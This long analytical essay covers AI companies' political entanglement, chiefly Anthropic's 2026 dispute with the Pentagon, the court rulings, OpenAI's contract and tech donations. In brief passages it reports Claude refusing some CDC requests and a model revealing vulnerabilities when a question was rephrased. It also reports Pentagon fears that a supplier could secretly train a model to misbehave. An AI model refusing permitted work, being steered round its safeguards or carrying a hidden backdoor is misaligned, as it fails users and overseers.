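Thompson also takes seriously Amodei's comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He says no government would have tolerated a private company that invented the bomb and tried to dictate terms to the military. Noah Smith, an economics writer and a friend of Amodei's, agrees in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force, so it can't let a company keep full control of something as powerful as a nuclear weapon.

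Wiblin objects that this treats what governments will predictably do as what they may rightly do. He also doubts that fear of private power explains the Pentagon's actions, because officials punished one company while giving a similar contract to its competitor. The nuclear comparison also points toward legislation, since Congress ended private ownership of the materials for nuclear weapons by passing the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. If frontier AI deserves the same treatment, Congress can pass a law that covers every developer, and a chief executive's objections won't matter much. But the comparison doesn't show that a company must accept a secretary's contract terms in the meantime.

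Still, the worry about unelected executives is a good one, and Ball accepts much of it. Although he called the attack on Anthropic a blow to private property, he thinks companies probably shouldn't try to set limits like these on military policy, and the military probably shouldn't agree to them. The University of Oxford (2026) published a comment that blames gaps in the rules for military AI. These gaps are older than this administration, and company policies have been filling them. If they were left unfilled, officials would decide alone, at least until Congress acted.

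Opinion polls don't settle who should decide. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies restrict military uses as said the military should use the tools however it wants. But a company that relies on this poll should also consider one cited in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026). In that poll, 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data center construction, and no frontier developer has treated the result as an instruction.

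Austin also applies the complaint about unelected executives to Altman, who had told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. She objects that a few executives and officials are making such choices in private meetings without political accountability. Chief executives who cooperate with the White House are also unelected, and may have more influence over policy than those who refuse.

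### When does influence justify staying?

Under Altman's argument, companies can work with a government and still object to what it does. He told the Pentagon before and after signing that he opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. So a company may think an administration is doing serious wrong and still believe it can do more good by staying involved.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of this choice. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. But voice is generally more effective when the listener believes the speaker might leave, and an unconditional promise to work with every administration would rule out leaving.

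Altman said OpenAI would switch off its models if the Pentagon broke the agreed rules, but not because it disagreed with a lawful military decision. Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) also quotes his hope that having the best models would keep the government willing to cooperate "even if our safety stack annoys them". That should work only while competitors remain behind or insist on similar safeguards.

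Hirschman also described how an organisation can make its critics ineffective. Some officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration opposed the Vietnam War but stayed, partly because they believed they could moderate it. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and therefore easy to discount. This allowed the doubters to feel they had done their duty and their colleagues to feel they had listened. An AI company that privately objects to every escalation but keeps supplying the administration could end up in the same position.

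Fear can weaken a company's voice too. Mike Masnick's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (Techdirt, 2026) criticises Amodei for apologising for a leaked memo in his March 5 statement and for expressing pride in working with a department that was trying to destroy his company. The tone is deferential, but Amodei gave up nothing of substance, since he kept both exceptions and said Anthropic would sue.

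The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people share responsibility for a wrong they intentionally take part in, even if it would have happened without them. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden, where no single airman made much difference. On this view, OpenAI can't excuse supplying AI for a harmful use by saying that xAI would have supplied it instead.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin are more willing to weigh costs and benefits in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They think the blame for helping a wrongdoer depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper contributes, what the helper knows and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's aims. Helping may still be the best choice overall. One of their cases is the aid workers who fed refugees in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide, in camps controlled by the killers. Some agencies left and others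 stayed, and Lepora and Goodin think staying could be justified even though it helped the killers.

A company that says it keeps working with a government to influence it has less to show than an aid agency, which can count the people it feeds. The company also earns money or goodwill by staying, so its own word isn't enough. Good evidence would include a specific request the company made before the decision, some sign of what officials had planned to do, and a change that other pressures don't explain just as well. It would also help to know what the company would have done if officials had refused.

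OpenAI's Pentagon contract is partial evidence that a company can influence a government by working with it. Within days of signing, OpenAI was renegotiating to add an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of Americans, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026). Luckey suggested in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) that somebody with better manners could probably have won policies equivalent to Anthropic's. But Anthropic's exit may well have made OpenAI more influential. The renegotiation followed Anthropic's refusal and a public backlash against OpenAI, which gave the Pentagon reasons to avoid a second public fight.

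The other test went badly. Altman said he had hurried the deal partly to calm the conflict, and he publicly asked the Pentagon to reverse its decision on Anthropic. He had good access to officials, but four days later Anthropic received a letter confirming the designation.

### Altman's message on immigration enforcement

Altman had already tried combining criticism with access in January 2026, after immigration agents in Minneapolis killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. "What's happening with ICE is going too far," he wrote to OpenAI's employees about Immigration and Customs Enforcement. He called pushing back against overreach an American duty. In the same message, he called Trump "a very strong leader" and hoped the president would "rise to this moment and unite the country". *Sam Altman reportedly says ICE ‘is going too far’ while praising Trump* (Munis, 2026) describes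 the message based on a transcript obtained by the New York Times.

Altman also told employees that he had spoken to administration officials that Monday. Trump softened his approach the same day. Over the weekend he had accused Minnesota's Democratic leaders of inciting insurrection, but now he reported productive conversations with the governor and the mayor of Minneapolis. Some federal agents, including the commander Gregory Bovino, were expected to leave the city the next day.

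The timing is consistent with Altman having some influence, but also with several other explanations. Pretti's death had caused an outcry, other chief executives had spoken up, and hundreds of tech workers had signed a petition the week before. Altman wrote that he was "encouraged by the last few hours of response", so the change had begun before he sent the message, and only his conversations with officials could have contributed to it. His requests to them aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether he changed a decision or was one of many people telling officials what they had already concluded.

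The praise could have been tactical, since a president may listen more readily to a friendly critic. It could also have been sincere, or a way of protecting OpenAI's access. The drawback is that anyone who read the message learned that OpenAI's chief executive objected to what ICE was doing but still admired the president responsible for it. Altman also raised the objection only inside the company. If the message hadn't reached a newspaper, the public would have seen only his earlier praise, such as his thanks to Trump at a White House dinner for being "pro-business".

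The complicity here would be fairly indirect. The petition asked technology companies to cancel their contracts with ICE, but Munis reports no use of OpenAI's models in the Minneapolis operation. On Lepora and Goodin's account, supplying tools for the operation would be much worse than praising the president who ordered it.

The evidence that private contact worked is better for San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In the autumn of 2025, Altman tried to persuade the administration not to carry out a large immigration operation there. That October, Trump announced that he had called off a planned "surge" of federal agents into the city after friends phoned him. He named Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Salesforce's Marc Benioff, along with unnamed "others", and also credited a request from the mayor, Daniel Lurie. Because there was a known plan and a specific request, and Trump himself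 explained the reversal, this is strong evidence that executives' calls can matter. It is much weaker evidence that Altman's efforts did, since Trump did not name him.

This kind of success fits poorly with Altman's own first premise. The executives didn't override the president, who made the final decision, and many residents were surely glad they called. But voters couldn't see what the executives said, and people in other cities had to hope that someone the president liked would call him on their behalf.

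## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic worked closely with the Pentagon before their dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and the company had earned a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it reached an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Eight months later, Hegseth formally declared the company a risk to national security. Most of what outsiders know about the months in between comes from emails, memos and sworn declarations that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

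### From contract to ultimatum

Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026, those terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Amodei traded draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9 Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract it signed. This probably left Michael less room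 to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would now go against the secretary's policy.

Anthropic had a different reason for each exception. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that could disappear as models improve. It opposed mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and better models wouldn't change that objection. The company also said that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had never affected any government mission.

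Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military couldn't do without it.

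Amodei refused in public on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began dropping Claude.

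Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's reasons

Defense officials said they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into use, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. They mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security. This is the argument from democratic legitimacy. The Pentagon also had practical worries, which Michael set out in a four-page memo on March 2 and in later declarations.

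The best of these concerned speed. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a software supplier's approval. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to stop it, but officials might still have wondered whether Anthropic would object the next time.

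Nobody can fully inspect how a large model reaches its answers, so Michael also worried that a supplier could in principle train a new version to misbehave in certain situations without the customer noticing. The government's lawyers also cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. But the episode showed that a supplier's choices about refusals can interrupt an agency's work.

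Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why officials went so much further, especially as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

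Michael explained that he no longer trusted the company. He wrote that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat" during the negotiations, partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That sentence later badly hurt the government's case in court.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic, so the company has had two court cases, with opposite results. Section 3252 of the laws governing the military lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military information systems. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives federal agencies a similar power over the technology they buy. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that the government had previously used Section 3252 against foreign companies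 such as Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei, and apparently never against an American one.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Warning to the company | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where a company can sue | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
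| Ruling | Lin struck the designation down on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that under the 2018 Act, a company has 60 days to take its case directly to the appeals court. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

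On March 26, less than a month after Trump's post, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation. She ruled against all three in August. Her most important finding was that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

To prove retaliation, a company first has to show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without saying anything in public.

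Lin didn't believe the Pentagon's stated fear that Anthropic might sabotage the military. The Pentagon had used Claude under the same two restrictions for about two years, and nobody there had recorded a concern about the supply chain. The subject came up only after the dispute reached the press. Hegseth and Trump attacked the company's "rhetoric" and ideology when they announced the punishment, and Michael cited its public statements in his memo. Michael was also still trying to close a deal with Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

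Little was left of the government's technical case by then. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that it can't access, change or observe a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government didn't contest this. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model.

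Lin also found that the designation broke the statute. Section 3252 is about covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. The secretary must consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but the record contained no such explanation. Under the Pentagon's own rules, the risk assessment should have come from its intelligence under secretary, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

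The company didn't win everything. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, MeriTalk reported. Michael had already called her March order "a disgrace" with "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

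The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, focused on how unpredictable AI models are. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

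Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on September 25. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk the Act covers (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They also said that weighing the dangers of a new technology was the secretary's job and that he had broken neither the Act nor the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. Fifteen outside briefs had supported Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges and another from retired military officers, while only Thayer's had supported the Pentagon.

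The courts disagreed partly because the statutes differ. It is easier to show that "any person" might interfere with a system than that "an adversary" might. The appeals court was also reviewing a narrower action, Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, while Lin had to consider a government-wide ban and a boycott that the government's lawyers wouldn't defend.

But the judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted, and the wording of the statutes can't explain that. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) gives the appeals court's position in its title, that the cause was Anthropic's refusal and not its speech. The best evidence for this is probably Hegseth's ultimatum, in which he threatened to designate Anthropic if it rejected the terms and doesn't seem to have demanded that Amodei stop talking to reporters. Lin's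 best evidence is the scale of the punishment. A secretary who only wanted a more dependable supplier had no need to stop defence contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Both could be right about different parts of the punishment, if Hegseth excluded Anthropic because it refused and added the rest because of the publicity.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also complained that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. Anthropic has a helpful precedent on that point. In August the same court ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a chance to respond before labelling it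 a Chinese military company.

The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, since the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but the wider bans aren't in force.

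### Did OpenAI get the same limits?

On February 26, the day Amodei refused, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company shared Anthropic's red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. He said he would seek a contract covering all uses except those that were unlawful or unsuited to the cloud. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms without such exceptions, Axios reported, but officials didn't see its model, Grok, as a full replacement for Claude.

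The next day, OpenAI announced an agreement that let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The extracts it published bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract tied this limit to the rules in force at signing, so officials couldn't loosen it by changing the policy. The models would run only in the cloud, which makes it hard to build them into a weapon that has to work without a connection. A few days later, OpenAI added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys.

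In a memo to staff that leaked the following week, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of its messaging "straight up lies". He was angry and had just lost a customer to a rival, so his description deserves somewhat less weight. The amended contract's surveillance terms seem fairly close to what Anthropic wanted, although much depends on what counts as "deliberate".

The difference on weapons is larger. Pentagon policy doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, but it requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force and a senior review of certain systems. A weapon that passed the review could lawfully choose its own targets. Anthropic's exception would have forbidden that use, but OpenAI's contract wording apparently doesn't, so OpenAI would have to rely on its technical safeguards to prevent it.

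OpenAI was better placed than Anthropic to enforce its limits. Anthropic's limits existed only in writing, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude, whereas OpenAI kept control of its safeguards after signing. If officials were mainly worried about a supplier interfering with operations, it's odd that they preferred OpenAI's arrangement. They may have trusted Altman more, or they may have cared most about getting the words "all lawful purposes" into the contract.

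### The June export controls and the repair

Relations with the rest of the administration began to recover in April, when Anthropic briefed officials on its new model, Mythos. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on the model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA reportedly began using it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was still defending both designations in court.

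On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, prompted the ban. They reportedly found that Fable would reveal software vulnerabilities if they rephrased a question, and took the finding to the White House. Anthropic said the flaw was minor and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could produce the same information. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that writes secure code. Chris Wysopal, who co-founded the security company Veracode and signed the letter, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding.

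It is unclear how much the earlier quarrel contributed. Hegseth welcomed the news and boasted that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever". But later that month the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so officials were worried about more than one company's models, though they had given Anthropic an order rather than a request.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and the controls ended on July 1. Curi credits much of the repair to Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who later praised Trump's post about data centers. Brown spoke several times with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Personality differences had made the conflict worse, according to Curi, so sending someone other than Amodei may have helped.

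On September 1 Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic." He added, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Curi doesn't report what the administration had asked for, so it's difficult to judge what Anthropic conceded to repair the relationship. Anthropic didn't drop its lawsuits or accept the Pentagon's terms. But trust that depends on doing what officials ask is presumably easy to lose. Trump was less friendly that month, and mockingly called Amodei a "perfect little angel" online.

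### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin's court that the designation and the bans could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

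Some of the harm reached companies outside the dispute. Figma, which makes design software, had built features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies. In May it warned investors that the dispute could hurt those sales, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in November. Revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, which implies roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. A loss of $3 billion would have been about 9% of the total for those nine months. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic took in $200 million, the full value of its Pentagon agreement, in a little over a day.

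The government's lawyers used the company's growth to argue that the designation had done it no real harm. Lin gave this little weight, because the growth came after she had suspended most of the measures in March. The growth does show that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but she was right that it can't show what would have happened if contractors had had to choose between Claude and the Pentagon for the rest of the year. The boycott of Anthropic's other business, which could have crippled the company, lasted less than a month.

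In the prospectus for its stock market listing, published on October 26, Anthropic warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also says its public positions could expose it to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in contracts and staff visas. The export controls might return too. The company doesn't promise to change course and expects to continue its political advocacy, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks these outcomes are.

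### The law firms that settled and the ones that sued

Large law firms had faced a similar choice a year earlier. In spring 2025 Trump issued orders against Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, largely over clients they had represented and lawyers they had employed. He suspended their security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and told agencies to look for contracts with the firms' clients that they could cancel. The threat to clients, much like Hegseth's ban on contractors, gave customers a reason to leave.

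Paul Weiss settled within a week. It promised $40 million of free legal work for causes that it and the administration both supported, and Trump withdrew his order. Eight more firms made deals before he could issue orders against them, which brought the promised total to about $940 million. The other four firms on Trump's list sued. In May and June 2025, four judges struck down the orders against them as unconstitutional, and the government appealed.

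The firms that sued did better in the trial courts than the settling firms had feared. Settling brought quick relief, but on vague terms. Trump soon talked about having the firms that settled work on trade negotiations and for the coal industry, which some of them hadn't expected. Several partners left Paul Weiss to start their own firm.

But the two groups already differed. Many of the firms that settled earn most of their money from mergers and other corporate deals, where clients need good relations with federal regulators. The four that sued are better known for litigation and could use the case to demonstrate their skills. Each group may have chosen what suited it. Anthropic hired WilmerHale for its fight with the Pentagon. Mortlock and his co-authors, who advised contractors on the designation, work at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, which had settled for $100 million.

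The law firms also had an easier case. Trump's orders against them didn't rest on a statute like the 2018 Act, and none of the firms supplied software to the military. Courts let the government choose its suppliers fairly freely, so a company that refuses contract terms should expect to lose the contract. It has a much better chance of stopping officials from targeting its other customers.

### How much can other companies learn from this?

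Refusing worked out better for Anthropic than Hegseth's announcement suggested it would. The company kept both exceptions, and its business grew. But it had unusual advantages. Federal work was a small part of its revenue, it could pay for two large lawsuits at once, and within weeks it had a model that other agencies badly wanted. A smaller company that lived on Pentagon contracts might have gone bankrupt before any judge ruled.

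OpenAI's accommodation won it a contract and some of the limits it wanted, but gave it little protection elsewhere. The White House still asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 four months later. Talks ended a dispute faster than the courts did. Anthropic got the export controls lifted in 19 days but waited more than five months for Lin's final ruling. But a court ruling comes with published reasons and binds the officials involved, while the terms on which Commerce relented are mostly unknown and could change at its discretion.

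The recovery has at least two possible explanations. Brown may have persuaded officials, or they may have decided that they needed Mythos and Fable too much to keep fighting Anthropic. If the models were the reason, a company with an average model couldn't expect the same result from sending a more likeable negotiator.

These cases also aren't independent. OpenAI negotiated knowing that the Pentagon had just lost its main supplier, and most of the law firms that settled had seen Paul Weiss settle first. All of the cases involve one president, so we can't tell from them whether other administrations would act the same way.

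The public cases may not be typical of this administration. Mortlock and his co-authors advised companies to consider the risks to their business and reputation before negotiating with it. Companies that took this advice and stayed away, or that quietly accepted terms they disliked, won't appear in any court record.

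## When does engagement become political entanglement?

Engagement becomes political entanglement when a company's fortunes or conduct come to depend on the favour of particular politicians or a party. This usually happens slowly, and it can happen without any quarrel with the administration. The company gives money to the president's projects, wins contracts, hires people who know his staff and praises him in public. It can do all of this and still be free to disagree, but each step gives it a bit more to lose by disagreeing.

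It matters whether a political gift comes from a company or from one of its executives. A company's gift presumably serves its business, while an executive's own gift may reflect only personal politics. Officials will probably remember which company a donor runs, but anyone who adds the two kinds of gifts together can no longer tell what the company itself decided.

| Recipient or purpose | Company money | Executives' own money |
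|---|---|---|
| Trump's 2025 inauguration | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft: $1 million each | Altman: $1 million |
| MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC | Tools for Humanity, which Altman co-founded: $5 million | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife: $25 million |
| White House ballroom | Nvidia and Apple: $25 million each; Google: $22 million; Microsoft: $10 million; Amazon: $5 million | Some technology executives also gave |
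| Public First groups, which favour AI safeguards | Anthropic: $40 million, not for use in elections | Amodei: $1 million, which can go to campaigns |
| Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia: about $7.5 million combined | None |

### How gifts create expectations

Trump's second inaugural committee raised $239 million, more than twice the previous record, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025). Entrepreneur's *President Donald Trump Raised a Record $239 Million for His Inauguration* (2025) reports that Biden's committee raised $62 million in 2021, though that was during the pandemic. Technology companies had given to inaugurations before, but this time Microsoft doubled its usual gift and Google more than tripled its own, according to GZERO Media.

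About 140 donors gave at least $1 million, Deccan Herald reported, and many announced their gifts early, partly so people would know. With that many donors, $1 million can't have bought much special attention. It was more like an entry fee, and its main effect may have been to make a large company that gave nothing stand out.

Donors gave much more to Trump's next project, a new White House ballroom. In October 2025 the White House named 37 donors but not the amounts they gave, and Nvidia wasn't on the list. A year later the Washington Post obtained a fundraising spreadsheet that listed 67 donations worth $333 million, including $77 million from donors who had asked to stay anonymous (Stanciuc, *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post says*, 2026). Such gifts aren't subject to contribution limits or disclosure requirements, according to Bishop's *Leaked list shows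 what Microsoft, Amazon and other tech giants are giving* (2026).

The secrecy hid a lot. In Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump*, a count from before the leak, 28 technology companies had given $48.6 million to the inauguration and the ballroom together. The five companies in the table committed $87 million to the ballroom alone. (A campaign group's higher figure of over $126 million, in Tech Oversight Project's *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), includes executives' gifts.)

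Google paid the $22 million to settle a private lawsuit that Trump had brought against YouTube, so it was hardly a gift. But Trump's Justice Department was fighting Google in two antitrust cases at the time, which gave the company reasons to settle that had nothing to do with the merits of the suit.

Gruber's *Secret Documents Reveal Donors Behind $330 Million for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) quotes a summary of the Post's finding that some previously unnamed donors had benefited from regulatory decisions or government contracts and, in one case, a pardon for a family member. About half the money came from companies that held federal contracts during Trump's second term, or from their executives. That is weaker evidence that donors got something in return than it may seem, because almost every very large American company sells something to the government. Nvidia said it was proud to give to a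 nonpartisan trust and that its support for the country is separate from its business interests. No public document shows that an official promised Nvidia anything.

Expectations can arise without a promise, though. Nvidia needs the administration's permission to sell its better chips in China, and both sides know it. A chief executive in that position who is asked for money has to consider how a refusal would look. Bishop mentions the worry that companies felt pressured to give. A company that gives for that reason is already entangled, even if it never asks for a favour.

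### Super PACs and lobbying

Two networks of AI super PACs spent against each other in 2026. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, started in August 2025 with money from Brockman and investors in OpenAI. It and its affiliates had raised over $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The other network, Public First, wants stricter rules. Its lead nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

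The networks had supported or opposed 40 congressional candidates by then, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on one Democrat, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on large AI developers. State legislators considering similar laws have probably noticed this spending.

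By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent mostly in safe seats, where money rarely changes the result, so it may also have been buying goodwill from candidates who would have won anyway. Its larger bets did badly. Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow", but many Republicans without the AI industry's backing also lost that night.

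Anthropic is on one side of this fight, though less directly than people first assumed. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction on the first gift, and Anthropic (2026) said in July that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Even so, if Anthropic pays for a group's public education work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Amodei's personal $1 million donation has no such limit, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

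Both networks support candidates of both parties, so neither ties a company to one party. But politicians now have reason to see OpenAI and Anthropic as backers of rival camps, even though much of the money came from individuals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's gifts to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors at over $180 million, including gifts from companies' executives and investors. The organisation's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that accuses two of Leading the Future's affiliates of hiding their spending behind shell companies.

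Nvidia's one ballroom gift was more than three times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Their lobbying spending that quarter was 22% higher than in the second and nearly 60% higher than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it for companies to lobby on. The totals don't show what the companies asked for, and some of them want more oversight. The law required them to disclose their lobbying, while the size of Nvidia's gift became public through a leak.

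### How revenue and ownership create dependence

A company that gets most of its revenue from the government can't easily risk angering it. Palantir, which sells data and AI software, earned 55% of its revenue from governments in 2024. Few frontier developers depend on federal contracts this directly. Anthropic, for example, grew without the Pentagon's business.

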